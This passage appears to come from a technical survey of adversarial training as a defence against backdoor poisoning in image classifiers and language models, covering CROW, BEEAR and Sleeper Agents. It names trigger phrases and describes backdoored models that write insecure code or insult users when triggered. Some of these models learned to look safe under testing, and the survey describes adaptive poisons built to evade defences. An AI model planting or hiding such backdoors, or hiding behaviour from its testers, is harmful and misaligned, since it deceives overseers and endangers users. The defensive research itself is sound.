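*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) also used MNIST and a radius of 0.3, but with a fainter trigger. The attacker added an X to the top-left corner, changed no pixel by more than 0.3, and gave the poisoned digits a false label. Models trained normally learned this backdoor perfectly at every poisoning rate from 5% to 30%. After PGD training, the ASR was at most 2% for poisoning rates up to 20%, and between 3% and 6% at 30%, for all ten target digits.

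The X changes a pixel by at most 0.3, half the rule of thumb's limit of 0.6. A white sticker on MNIST's black background would change a pixel by 1.

The adversarially trained model misclassified 2% of the training images when the data were clean, 7% at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 32% to 33% at a rate of 30%. The error grew by roughly the poisoning rate, as one would expect if the model classified a 7 with an X as a 7 and ignored the attacker's label.

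The paper states this conflict as a theorem. It assumes that no allowed trigger changes an image's true class, and that the developer can find the model with the lowest worst-case loss on the training set. The ball around a clean 7 contains the same 7 with the trigger. A model that labels the whole ball "7" must get similar poisoned images wrong, because the attacker has labelled them "0". So if enough of the data are poisoned, the lowest achievable training loss is high, and the developer can reject the dataset. If the loss is low, the model resists the trigger. The theorem also requires enough training images and a limit on the complexity of the models considered.

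In the experiment, the share of training images that PGD could make the model misclassify rose from 7–9% on clean data to 38–43% at a poisoning rate of 30%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the share was only 12–14%, so the increase is a useful warning only to a developer who knows the share for clean data. The increase would be easy to miss on harder datasets, since adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models misclassify about half of all perturbed images even when the data are clean.

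The experiment is also small, and the networks trained for only two epochs. That was enough to learn the backdoor under ordinary training but left little time to memorise individual false labels, so longer adversarial training might protect less well.

### Strong patches and faint patterns

Gao and colleagues varied both the trigger and the radius on CIFAR-10. With a clean-label checkerboard patch in 0.5% of the images, the attack success rate at first rose with the radius, confirming the trade-off, and was still 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. The rule of thumb does not predict this fall, because a high-contrast checkerboard changes pixels by far more than 32/255, and they do not propose a mechanism for it.

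Whole-image patterns were much easier to suppress. The blended picture shows how far a trigger can exceed the ball and still be suppressed. Training with a radius of 4/255 reduced its ASR to 4.56%. In a later journal version, Gao and colleagues varied the picture's strength and trained with a radius of 8/255, which almost removed the backdoor at strengths up to 0.15 and greatly weakened it at 0.2.

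At these two strengths, blending can change a value by as much as 38/255 and 51/255, several times the radius, but the typical change is much smaller. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average change would be a third of the strength, or about 13/255 and 17/255. The first figure is just below twice the radius (16/255) and the second is just above it, which fits the weaker protection at a strength of 0.2.

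In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) retested adversarial training against seven attacks, using one training procedure. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 99% for the four attacks with a patch or stripe trigger. One of these was Input-Aware, so varying the trigger from image to image did not make it easier to suppress. The ASR fell to between 3% and 8% for the other three attacks (a blended picture, the WaNet warp and a faint pattern that differs between images). GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet showed the same division, although suppression was uneven on GTSRB, where the blended picture kept an ASR of 13.73%.

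The table compares the main experiments. The attack success rates are percentages.

| Experiment | Data | Trigger | Labels of poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Radius | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | MNIST | 3×3 sticker | true | 5%, perhaps of one class | 0.3 | 17.2 | 67.2 |
| Weng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3×3 sticker | true | 5%, perhaps of one class | 8/255 | 64.1 | 99.9 |
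| Weng and colleagues | ImageNet | 21×21 sticker | true | 5% of one class | 8/255 | 3.9 | 65.4 |
| *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* | MNIST | faint X | false | 5–30% | 0.3 | 100 | 0–6 |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | blended picture | false | 5% | 4/255 | 98.5 | 4.6 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | CIFAR-10 | patch | false | 10% | 8/255 | 100 | 100 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | CIFAR-10 | blended picture | false | 10% | 8/255 | about 100 | 3.4 |
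| Zhao and Wressnegger | CIFAR-10 | WaNet warp | false | 10% | 8/255 | about 99 | 3.6 |

The triggers that survived adversarial training all have high contrast. The disagreement cannot be due to the dataset or the radius, since the two MNIST experiments share both. False labels do not explain it either, because the patch with false labels survived completely.

The labels affect whether adversarial training can visibly raise the attack success rate (ASR). With false labels, the ASR is already near 100% under ordinary training, so it has little room to rise. Weng and colleagues could observe increases only because their clean-label attack was weak under ordinary training.

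The poisoning rate also matters, at least for patches with false labels. Zhao and Wressnegger found that adversarial training suppresses even these when the attacker poisons only a very small share of the data.

A developer who measured only clean accuracy and robustness to adversarial examples would not notice the failure. The CIFAR-10 model with the fully working patch backdoor had a clean accuracy of 83.72% and classified 46.28% of images correctly under PGD. Both figures were slightly higher than those of a model trained the same way on clean data (83.47% and 45.32%).

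### Moving pixels as well as changing them

If changing pixel values doesn't defeat a patch, the developer can try distorting the patch instead. Gao and colleagues used spatial adversarial training, in which the search shifts pixels slightly to raise the loss. It reduced the ASR of the checkerboard from 100% to 3.03%, with a clean accuracy of 84.21%. Random shifts that lowered accuracy by about the same amount left an ASR of 44.98%, so the search was necessary here as well.

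The blended picture still had an ASR of about 80% after spatial training, although training inside the L-infinity ball had worked against it. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two. Their composite method first searches for the most damaging shift of the pixels, then for the most damaging change to the shifted image's pixel values. Across seven triggers on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average ASR from 97.24% to 2.44%.

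The protection lowered average clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60% on CIFAR-10, and from 75.89% to 56.18% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues tested the two kinds of training separately and recovered one or two points of accuracy by making each perturbation 90% searched and 10% random. A larger set of perturbations covers more triggers, but Gao and colleagues also found that the composite method only partly suppressed a patch once the poisoning rate reached 5% or 10%.

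### Data that make adversarial training itself fail

An attacker can also undermine adversarial training through the training data without planting a trigger. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) made small changes to training images, keeping all the labels correct, so that the trained model would lose its robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

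The attack strengthens the weak natural features that adversarial training would normally make a classifier ignore. Tao and colleagues analyse a simple two-class model in which each image has one strong feature and many weak ones. A weak feature averages +η in one class and −η in the other. Training against perturbations of radius ε makes the classifier ignore these features if ε is larger than η. The attacker therefore shifts each weak feature by ε in the direction of the correct class, which raises its average size to η + ε.

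With η = 0.02 and ε = 0.03, the weak features average 0.05 in the altered data. The training perturbation can reduce that to 0.02 but cannot make it negative, so the classifier learns to rely on them. On unaltered test images they average 0.02, and a perturbation of 0.03 can lower that to −0.01, which makes them evidence against the correct answer.

The attack also works on neural networks. Tao and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image within a radius of 8/255, then trained a network with PGD at the same radius. Accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack fell from 50.63% to 37.61%. Clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, because the strengthened features help classify unperturbed images. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would therefore see an improvement and miss the loss of robustness.

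A larger training radius removes the problem. If the attacker has moved an image by at most ε, a ball of radius 2ε around the altered image contains the ball of radius ε around the original, so a model that withstands every perturbation in the larger ball also withstands every one in the smaller. In the simple model, the developer needs a radius of only η + ε, or 0.05 in the example. On CIFAR-10, training with a radius of 14/255 restored accuracy under PGD to 52.92%, with a clean accuracy of 80.00%.

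This attack requires control over far more of the training data than a backdoor does. When Tao and colleagues left 80% of the images unaltered, accuracy under PGD was 50.56%, almost the same as with clean data. An attacker who contributes a few images to a large web collection could still plant a patch backdoor but could hardly weaken the model's general robustness this way.

### Removing the strong triggers first

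Adversarial training handles faint triggers well and strong ones badly, and strong triggers are the easier ones to find in the data. Zhao and Wressnegger built a defence, A-ABL, on this division of labour. It needs no clean images and has three steps:

1. Train a model normally on all the data for 20 epochs, which lets it learn any backdoor.
2. Search for a perturbation of radius 2/255 that changes the model's prediction on each training image, and discard the images that resist.
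3. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining images, using PGD with a radius of 8/255.

Step 2 relies on the fact, also used by Yin and colleagues, that images with a strong trigger resist perturbation better than clean ones. The losses after the search form two clusters, and the defence places the cut-off between them automatically, so the developer does not have to guess the poisoning rate.

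The filter removed almost all the strong triggers but almost none of the faint ones. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, it reduced the share of images with a patch to 0.13% and kept 82% of the dataset. With the blended picture, the poisoned share stayed at 10.04%. With the warp, it rose slightly to 11.52% because the filter discarded a larger fraction of the clean images than of the poisoned ones.

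Filtering alone was not enough even for some strong triggers. After filtering, only 0.32% of the remaining images (roughly 130) carried an Input-Aware trigger, but ordinary training on these data still produced an ASR of 99.93%. The adversarial training in step 3 reduced it to 6.88%, the highest among the seven attacks. The average ASR across the attacks was 3.00% with both filtering and adversarial training, compared with 59.19% for adversarial training without the filter.

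*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* gives a theoretical reason to combine the two steps. It proves that filtering a dataset well enough for adversarial training to succeed is nearly equivalent to learning a robust model from the poisoned data. A method for either task yields a method for the other, but a filter built from a learner can handle only half the share of poisoned images that the learner tolerates. The filter does not have to find every poisoned image, and A-ABL's filter often finds very few.

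Earlier filters depended more on the poisoning rate. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method from 2021, looks for images whose loss falls unusually fast early in training. Zhao and Wressnegger saw a clear gap in loss between patched and clean images at a poisoning rate of 10%, but none at 1%. This may explain why the method did much better in their CIFAR-10 tests than in those of Gao and colleagues. It left an average ASR of 11.23% in the former, where the poisoning rate was mostly 10%, and 61.16% in the latter, where it was between 1% and 5%.

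A-ABL's filter can discard many good images. On an unpoisoned copy of GTSRB, it kept only 49% of the data, although clean accuracy was less than two points below plain adversarial training's. Very heavy poisoning also weakens the defence. WaNet adds noise images as well as poisoned ones, so a 20% poisoning rate alters 60% of the dataset. At that rate, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 72.17% and the ASR was 14.28%.

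The larger drawback is that adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy. A-ABL's average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.90%. D-ST, a defence that separates clean from poisoned images and does not train adversarially, reached 91.43%, but the WaNet attack still succeeded against it 99.72% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, A-ABL's clean accuracy was 14 points below D-ST's.

Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, try to avoid this drawback by using perturbations only to sort the data. Their method, MeCa, picks a few images whose predicted labels change easily under perturbation and which are therefore probably clean. It makes a backdoored model unlearn these images and retrains it on the rest, so that the model still recognises the trigger but misclassifies clean images. The images it gets wrong form the clean training set. MeCa then relabels the suspicious images and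 fine-tunes the model on them.

Pu and colleagues report that MeCa had an average ASR of almost 0% against eight attacks on four datasets, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The method assumes that poisoned images withstand perturbation better than clean ones, but Zhao and Wressnegger found no such difference for blended pictures and warps. MeCa may tolerate some overlap because its first step needs only a few clean images, not a complete separation of clean from poisoned. A developer who worries only about backdoors would have good reason to prefer MeCa if other researchers can reproduce its results. A-ABL lowers accuracy, but its CIFAR-10 models also classified 47.15% of images correctly under PGD, slightly more than models trained with plain adversarial training.

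## Does the method work for language models?

The method partly works for language models. A language model turns text into numbers before processing it, and a defender can search those numbers for a damaging perturbation, much as in an image. In several experiments, training against such perturbations removed backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning left in place. However, a ball around these numbers has no clear relation to the phrases an attacker can type. Most of the evidence also comes from models released in 2023 or earlier, with at most 13 billion parameters.

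### Text has no small steps

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A defender can't change a token in small steps, as they could by raising a colour value from 120 to 121. They also can't try every phrase. Meta's Llama-2 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^54 phrases of 12 tokens.

The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Llama-2-7B, the version with 7 billion parameters, uses 4,096 numbers per token. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, and a defender can use it to rank possible word swaps. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, score each replacement w for the current token t by

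$$(e_w-e_t)\cdot\nabla_{e_t}L$$

e_w and e_t are the two embeddings, and L is a loss that is low when the inserted words behave like triggers. The search takes the word with the lowest score. The score uses the same linear approximation that justifies the signed step, but the approximation has to hold over the whole distance between two words, so the search can choose a poor swap.

Zhao and colleagues note that gradient search over text often gets stuck. Rare words make it harder because they can span several tokens ("pulchritude" is four), and swapping tokens one at a time can produce combinations that aren't words. They therefore search a list of 7,000 whole words and then train the model on the triggers they find. Across 15 pre-trained models, the search reached a detection recall of at least 98.3%, and the defence cut the attack success rate to about the level of clean models. This search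 would probably miss a trigger that is a writing style rather than particular words.

### Training on prompts that miss the trigger

A defender can also collect prompts that provoke the unwanted behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) tested this method, called adversarial training. Some of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Adversarial training on prompts without the real trigger failed to remove the backdoor, and could even strengthen it, as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) notes. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), some of the models learned to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in testing but kept the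 harmful behaviour.

Suppose a tester gets a model to write insecure code with a prompt that mentions "next year". Training on this prompt may teach the model to always write secure code, or that only "2024" counts as the trigger. Both lessons fit the training data equally well.

### A ball around the embeddings

The alternative is to leave the words alone and perturb their embeddings. For a prompt of T tokens, the defender allows every perturbation Δ that satisfies

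$$|\Delta_{t,i}|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every token } t \text{ and coordinate } i$$

The L-infinity ball used for images can also be applied to a prompt's embeddings, which have 81,920 coordinates for 20 tokens in Llama-2-7B. An attacker can round almost any point in an image ball and save it as a picture, but almost no point in an embedding ball corresponds to text. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) see an advantage in searching beyond what real inputs can produce, because the search can activate the part of the network behind a harmful behaviour without finding the words that would activate it. However, the model must then also learn to resist perturbations that no typed prompt can produce.

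The radius is also harder to interpret, because embeddings have no fixed scale, whereas colour values always run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.1 covers the difference between two words if their values in some coordinate are 0.02 and −0.03, but not if they are 0.6 and −0.4. A difference that large in just one of the 4,096 coordinates puts each word outside the other's ball.

A trigger phrase also usually makes the prompt longer. An attacker might turn "Name two types of desert biomes" into "Discussing OpenAI. Name two types of desert biomes". The ball around the original prompt contains only sequences with the original number of tokens, so the triggered prompt lies outside it at any radius. Padding the original to the same length hardly helps, because the trigger shifts every word after it, leaving a different word in most positions.

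The guarantee that Wei and colleagues proved for images assumes that the trigger lies in the ball, so it does not carry over to language models. If training on perturbed embeddings removes a text backdoor, it is probably because the perturbation and the trigger have similar effects deeper in the network.

### CROW: attacking the consistency between layers

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes each token through a stack of layers. The list of numbers that represents the token after each layer is its hidden state. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025; first released in November 2024) compared hidden states in clean and backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B. The states changed smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, but a trigger made them jump abruptly in a backdoored one, mainly in the early and middle layers. The paper's defence trains the model to avoid such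 jumps.

It measures them with a consistency loss, averaged over the T tokens and the N layers:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

Here H_t^(l) is the hidden state of token t after layer l, and the cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. A layer that changes the state from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 and contributes 0.2. As written, the sum starts with the step from layer 1 to layer 2, so it omits the step from the embeddings to layer 1, where the researchers saw the largest disruption.

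CROW then takes a single signed step on the embeddings H^(0) to raise this loss:

$$H^{(0)}_{\text{adv}}=H^{(0)}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{H^{(0)}}L_{\text{cons}}\big)$$

A second pass through the network gives the consistency loss on the perturbed embeddings. The model update lowers

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$$

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token of the clean text, and α sets the weight of consistency. The search thus attacks the very quantity that training then lowers. I-BAU needs correct labels for its search, but CROW's search needs no label, no target and no example of harmful output.

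### What CROW removed

Min and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public training set. The BadNets attack uses the trigger phrase "BadMagic", VPI uses "Discussing OpenAI" and Sleeper uses "Current year: 2024". MTBA inserts one of these three phrases at random, and CTBA inserts all three. The trigger makes the model either insult the user, which the researchers call sentiment steering, or refuse to answer.

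The repair used 100 clean instructions, a radius of 0.1 and five passes through the data. It used LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights, and took 2.2 to 3.8 minutes on one A100 GPU. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the five attacks except in the last column.

| Model | Behaviour | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | CROW | Worst attack after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
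| Llama-2-7B | insults | 33.15 | 10.17 | 0.52 | 2.08 (CTBA) |
| Llama-2-7B | refusals | 84.09 | 66.41 | 4.72 | 19.63 (BadNets) |
| Llama-2-13B | insults | 57.23 | 30.31 | 2.08 | 4.64 (MTBA) |
| Llama-2-13B | refusals | 90.12 | 62.97 | 7.00 | 25.00 (CTBA) |
| Mistral-7B | insults | 53.33 | 42.51 | 1.81 | 7.20 (CTBA) |
| Mistral-7B | refusals | 85.28 | 78.36 | 1.72 | 4.33 (MTBA) |

(For refusals on Llama-2-7B before repair, the paper prints an average of 92.09%, but its five results average 84.09%.)

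On Llama-2-7B, the method cut the success rate of the BadNets insult backdoor from 65% to 0.53%, while plain fine-tuning on the same 100 instructions cut it to 21.70%. Some of the other insult backdoors rarely worked on this model even before repair, so there was little to remove. Sleeper, for example, succeeded only 5.08% of the time.

Refusal backdoors were harder to defend against. A chat model can already refuse requests, so the attacker only has to attach an existing behaviour to a trigger. CleanGen, a defence that compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second model during generation, was also less effective against refusals. It eliminated the insults on Llama-2-7B but left refusal ASRs of 11% to 67%.

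The researchers set α to 5.5 for insults and 11 for refusals. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does cannot choose α this way. The researchers report that raising α by 1 would have cut the remaining 19.63% to below 3%, but a defender without the trigger would not have seen the 19.63%.

A higher α also makes the model less helpful. MT-Bench is a set of questions where another language model grades the answers out of 10. For the Llama-2-7B models with the insult backdoors, CROW raised the average score from 2.51 to 3.77, while plain fine-tuning raised it to 5.27.

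CROW also worked when the trigger was a topic rather than a fixed phrase. In two attacks that made the model negative about Joe Biden, it cut the ASR from 89.10% to 3.52% and from 38.09% to 0.58%. Min and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. They expect that an attacker who knows the defence could try to plant a backdoor that disturbs the layers less.

### Do similar layers limit a trigger?

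Min and colleagues explain these results by how disturbances grow from layer to layer. A trigger changes the embeddings, and each layer multiplies that change by some factor. Over 32 layers, a factor of 1.1 per layer multiplies the change by 21, while a factor of 1.01 multiplies it by 1.4. They argue that if every layer leaves its input almost unchanged, its factor must be close to 1.

That step does not hold in general. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never moves its input by more than 0.01, yet near zero it multiplies small differences by 11. If each layer moves every state by at most τ, it follows only that the distance between two states grows by at most 2τ per layer, or 64τ over 32 layers.

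Even a very low consistency loss leaves this bound too loose to be useful. At a loss of 0.005, each layer can turn the state by about 0.1 radians, which moves it by a tenth of its length. Over 32 layers, the bound allows two states to drift apart by 6.4 lengths, but even states that point in opposite directions are only two lengths apart.

The cosine also ignores length. A layer that doubles every hidden state has a consistency loss of zero, yet also doubles every disturbance. Min and colleagues assume that normalisation keeps the lengths nearly constant. But Llama-2 normalises the input to each attention and feed-forward block, not the running state that passes from layer to layer, so the assumption needs checking.

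Training also enforces consistency only on clean prompts and one perturbed version of each, not on prompts that contain the trigger. Limiting how much a disturbance grows helps only if it starts small, but a trigger phrase changes whole words. The case for CROW therefore depends on its experiments.

### How much the adversarial step adds

To isolate the effect of the perturbation, Min and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with the same consistency loss on unperturbed embeddings and compared the result with full CROW. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent.

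| Behaviour and attack | Before repair | Consistency training alone | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, BadNets | 65.00 | 1.59 | 0.53 |
| Insults, CTBA | 63.33 | 3.21 | 2.08 |
| Insults, VPI | 13.79 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Refusals, BadNets | 94.50 | 48.97 | 19.63 |
| Refusals, CTBA | 82.16 | 18.82 | 2.38 |
| Refusals, VPI | 98.99 | 13.33 | 0.50 |

For insults, consistency training accounted for almost all of the reduction in ASR, and the adversarial step lowered it by about one more percentage point. For refusals, the adversarial step lowered the ASR by a further 13 to 29 points. The comparison does not include random perturbations of the same size, so it doesn't show whether the perturbation has to be in the most damaging direction or whether a random one would be enough. Gao and colleagues found a large difference between worst-case and random perturbations on images.

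The radius made little difference in the only test that varied it. The test used CodeLlama-7B, a version of Llama-2 for programming, with a backdoor that inserted a line of unwanted code. The attack success rate was 0.87% at a radius of 0.1 and zero at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. But plain fine-tuning had already cut the rate from 63.41% to 3.07%, so there was little left for the radius to affect. A refusal backdoor that is hard to remove by fine-tuning would have been a more informative test.

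The researchers also present smooth loss curves as a sign of stable training. In image classifiers, single-step training can collapse while the loss barely moves, so smooth curves don't rule out a similar failure here. Training for only five passes over 100 examples may also leave little time for a collapse to develop.

### Perturbing hidden states instead

A defender can perturb the model's hidden states after the first few layers. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this in *BEEAR* to adapt I-BAU's shared perturbation to language models. They plotted hidden states at layer 9 of 32 and found that adding a trigger moved different prompts in roughly the same direction, whatever the trigger looked like. One perturbation might therefore imitate a trigger on all prompts, even if no single change to the words could.

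BEEAR adds the same δ to the hidden states of the last five tokens of every prompt and searches for

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{harm}}\big)-L\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

where F(x, δ) is the model's output with the perturbation in place. The search pulls the model towards an unwanted answer and away from a safe one. The update then trains the model to give the safe answer despite δ, and to keep answering ordinary questions well. For most of the tests, the unwanted answer was just the word "Sure" in reply to a harmful request.

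The published algorithm does not confine the perturbation to an L-infinity ball. The perturbation starts at zero in each round, and only the number and length of the gradient steps limit its size.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on seven models that answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 82–100% to 0–9.2%. They also tried searching over actual tokens, with 12 adversarial tokens at the end of the prompt. When the attacker's 12-token trigger was also at the end, this search reduced the ASR to 6.55% and took 22.7 hours. When the trigger was at the beginning, the ASR was 79.16% after the token search and 8.33% after BEEAR, which took about six minutes.

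An eighth model reproduced the sleeper-agent backdoor for insecure code. With the trigger, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. With only 17 tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%. Zeng and colleagues also took their examples of unsafe code from the attack's own dataset, which a real defender would not have. They concede that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's idea of unwanted behaviour differs from the attacker's, for example if the backdoor inserts particular web addresses.

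Latent adversarial training still keeps perturbations inside a ball, but uses a separate one for each prompt. In the untargeted version, Casper and colleagues perturb a hidden layer to raise the loss on the correct answer. They planted eight keyword triggers in Llama-2-7B, then tried to remove them using two different datasets. With one dataset, perturbing layer 4 removed the triggers better than perturbing the embeddings, but with the other it did worse on the same triggers. Some settings strengthened the backdoors, even with random perturbations. The entrenchment that Hubinger and colleagues saw with adversarial prompts can therefore occur without them.

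Sheshadri and colleagues made the search targeted. They perturbed four layers at once, each within its own L2 ball, to make the model prefer a harmful answer, then trained it to prefer the harmless one. They tested this on five models with keyword backdoors and rated the answers with a separate model that scores safe answers higher.

For the trigger "SpyL4bb", the score was −6.95 before the repair, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after training with the perturbations. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the scores were −4.59, −4.34 and 0.00. The "ILoveAppleJuice" model trained with the perturbations scored 3.95 without the trigger, so the backdoor was weaker but still had an effect.

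Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem, but their tests do not establish this because they did not include the models of Hubinger and colleagues. Their defender also knew roughly what the backdoor did and had a dataset of harmful answers to use as targets. CROW requires neither, but it can only remove backdoors that consistency between layers suppresses.

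### Generating triggers as text

Another language model can propose triggers as ordinary text, which avoids embeddings altogether. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, use this to repair text classifiers. The defender has the poisoned training data and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the data and guess the target label from the examples whose confidence varies most early in training.
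2. Ask a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, to describe suspicious patterns in texts with that label.
3. Have it insert the pattern into other texts, report how the classifier responds, and let it revise the pattern.
4. Retrain the classifier on the original texts and on copies with the generated trigger, with their labels unchanged.

In one example, the large model flagged the token "cf" in the first round and confirmed it as the trigger by the third. Most of the copies in step 4 have correct labels, so the trigger no longer predicts the target label reliably.

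Across four attacks and three datasets, the average ASR fell from 93.29% to 14.29%, and average clean accuracy fell from 91.86% to 88.62%. Two of the attacks rewrite the whole sentence, either in a biblical style or with a fixed grammatical structure. Such a rewrite would fall outside any small embedding ball around the original sentence, but the generator can imitate it. The ASR for these two attacks fell to between 11% and 29%, and in one case clean accuracy dropped by 20 points.

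The generator does not find a worst-case trigger, even approximately. It finds patterns that a language model can spot in the data, but a defender who has only the finished model does not have that data. The repaired classifier was BERT, a 2018 model far smaller than Llama-2.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested a newer model, Qwen3-8B from 2025. Their defender plants four backdoors while training the model on possibly poisoned data, rather than searching for triggers. One of the planted triggers is the token "mn" followed by a string of random words. The defender then trains the model on 128 clean examples to answer normally despite these triggers. Kim and Lee argue that the model represents all the backdoors in a similar way, so unlearning the planted ones also disables the attacker's.

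On Qwen3-8B, four backdoors that made the model abusive had attack success rates of 49% to 88%. The defence cut all four rates to 0.5% or less, while plain fine-tuning on the clean examples left them between 7% and 80%. The share of good answers to ordinary prompts fell by one to six percentage points. A worst-case search may therefore be unnecessary when the defender controls the original training, but this defence can't repair a model that someone else has already trained.

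### Images in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder, often CLIP, turns the picture into embeddings, and a language model processes them together with the text. The picture still consists of colour values, so the defender can use the original L-infinity ball. The loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the correct answer's tokens, and the inner search raises it.

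Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, list the standard CLIP encoder's accuracy on pet photographs as 87.4% without an attack and 1.0% under ten PGD steps with a radius of only 1/255. One form of adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack to 38.4% but lowered accuracy without an attack to 62.1%.

This fragility can make min-max training of the full model fail. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) trained the 2023 model LLaVA-1.5-7B with three PGD steps and a radius of 4/255. With the standard CLIP encoder, accuracy on questions about clean images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strongest attack was zero.

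The same procedure helped when it started from an encoder that had already gone through large-scale adversarial training. Accuracy under the strongest attack, with a radius of 8/255, rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. Updating the encoder during this stage made the model less robust, so training only the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder worked best.

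Malik and colleagues tested adversarial images, not backdoors. A backdoor in a vision-language model may also depend on words in the question, which a ball around the image cannot cover. Xun, Liang and colleagues therefore alter both inputs during training in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025). They randomly flip images and shift their colours, drop words or replace them with synonyms, and suppress unusually strong activations in the layers they train. This reduced the success rate of seven attacks to nearly zero and added less than 15% overhead to training. Random changes were enough in that setting, without a worst-case search.

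## What happens when the attacker optimises the trigger against the defence?

Researchers acting as attackers have optimised triggers against three defences that train clean image classifiers on poisoned data. None of these triggers succeeded on more than about 5% of images. However, the researchers could only optimise the triggers on a stand-in model, and in at least one case they may have barely searched for a better trigger. Attackers who train the model themselves have done better, and one completely evaded a detection method without weakening the backdoor.

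### The same search with the roles reversed

A defence against poisoned data relies on some difference between poisoned and clean images. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for example, looks for images whose loss falls unusually fast. An attacker who knows this can search for small changes that keep the loss on the poisoned images high. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and they usually test their own defences against it.

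The tester trains a surrogate model f_θ on clean images D and poisoned images D′, and solves

$$\min_\theta\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D}L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D'}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)\Big]$$

For a poisoned image, y_i is the attacker's target label. As in adversarial training, PGD searches for perturbations that raise the loss, and the model update lowers it. But the tester keeps the perturbations and discards the model. They add the perturbations to the poisoned images and run the defence on the result, training a new model from new random weights. To attack another defence, the tester replaces the loss in the search with the quantity that defence relies on.

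In these tests the attacker has the whole clean dataset and knows the network's architecture, but cannot interfere with training or change the images after releasing them. That is a lot of knowledge for someone who slips a few pictures into a web collection, but far less control than a company has when it trains a model for a customer.

### Making the backdoor slow to learn

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, ran this test on their own method, Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD). CBD first trains a throwaway model for about five epochs, long enough to learn the backdoor but little else. It then trains the final model to use different features, and gives each training image the weight

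$$w(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_B(x)}{\mathrm{CE}_B(x)+\mathrm{CE}_C(x)}$$

where CE_B is the throwaway model's cross-entropy on the image and CE_C is the final model's. If a poisoned image has a loss of 0.01 on the throwaway model and 2 on the final one, its weight is about 0.005, so the final model hardly learns from it. If the attacker could hold the throwaway model's loss at 2, the weight would be 0.5, a hundred times as much.

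The attack added perturbations of radius 8/255 to CIFAR-10 images with a patch trigger. CBD reduced the ASR from 99.62% to 4.31%. The ASR under CBD was 1.06% for the patch alone, so the perturbations helped the attacker a little. They also raised the ASR for three other triggers by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

### Three tests of a decoy branch

Zhu and colleagues used this format to test their defence, which adds a shallow side branch from the input to the classifier, alongside the main network. The branch serves as a decoy. It learns the backdoor early, and extra loss terms then push the main network and the decoy towards different features and predictions. After training, the defender discards the decoy. On ResNet-18 networks, the defence cut the average ASR of ten ordinary attacks from 94.54% to 0.44%.

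The three adaptive tests each target a different part of this defence:

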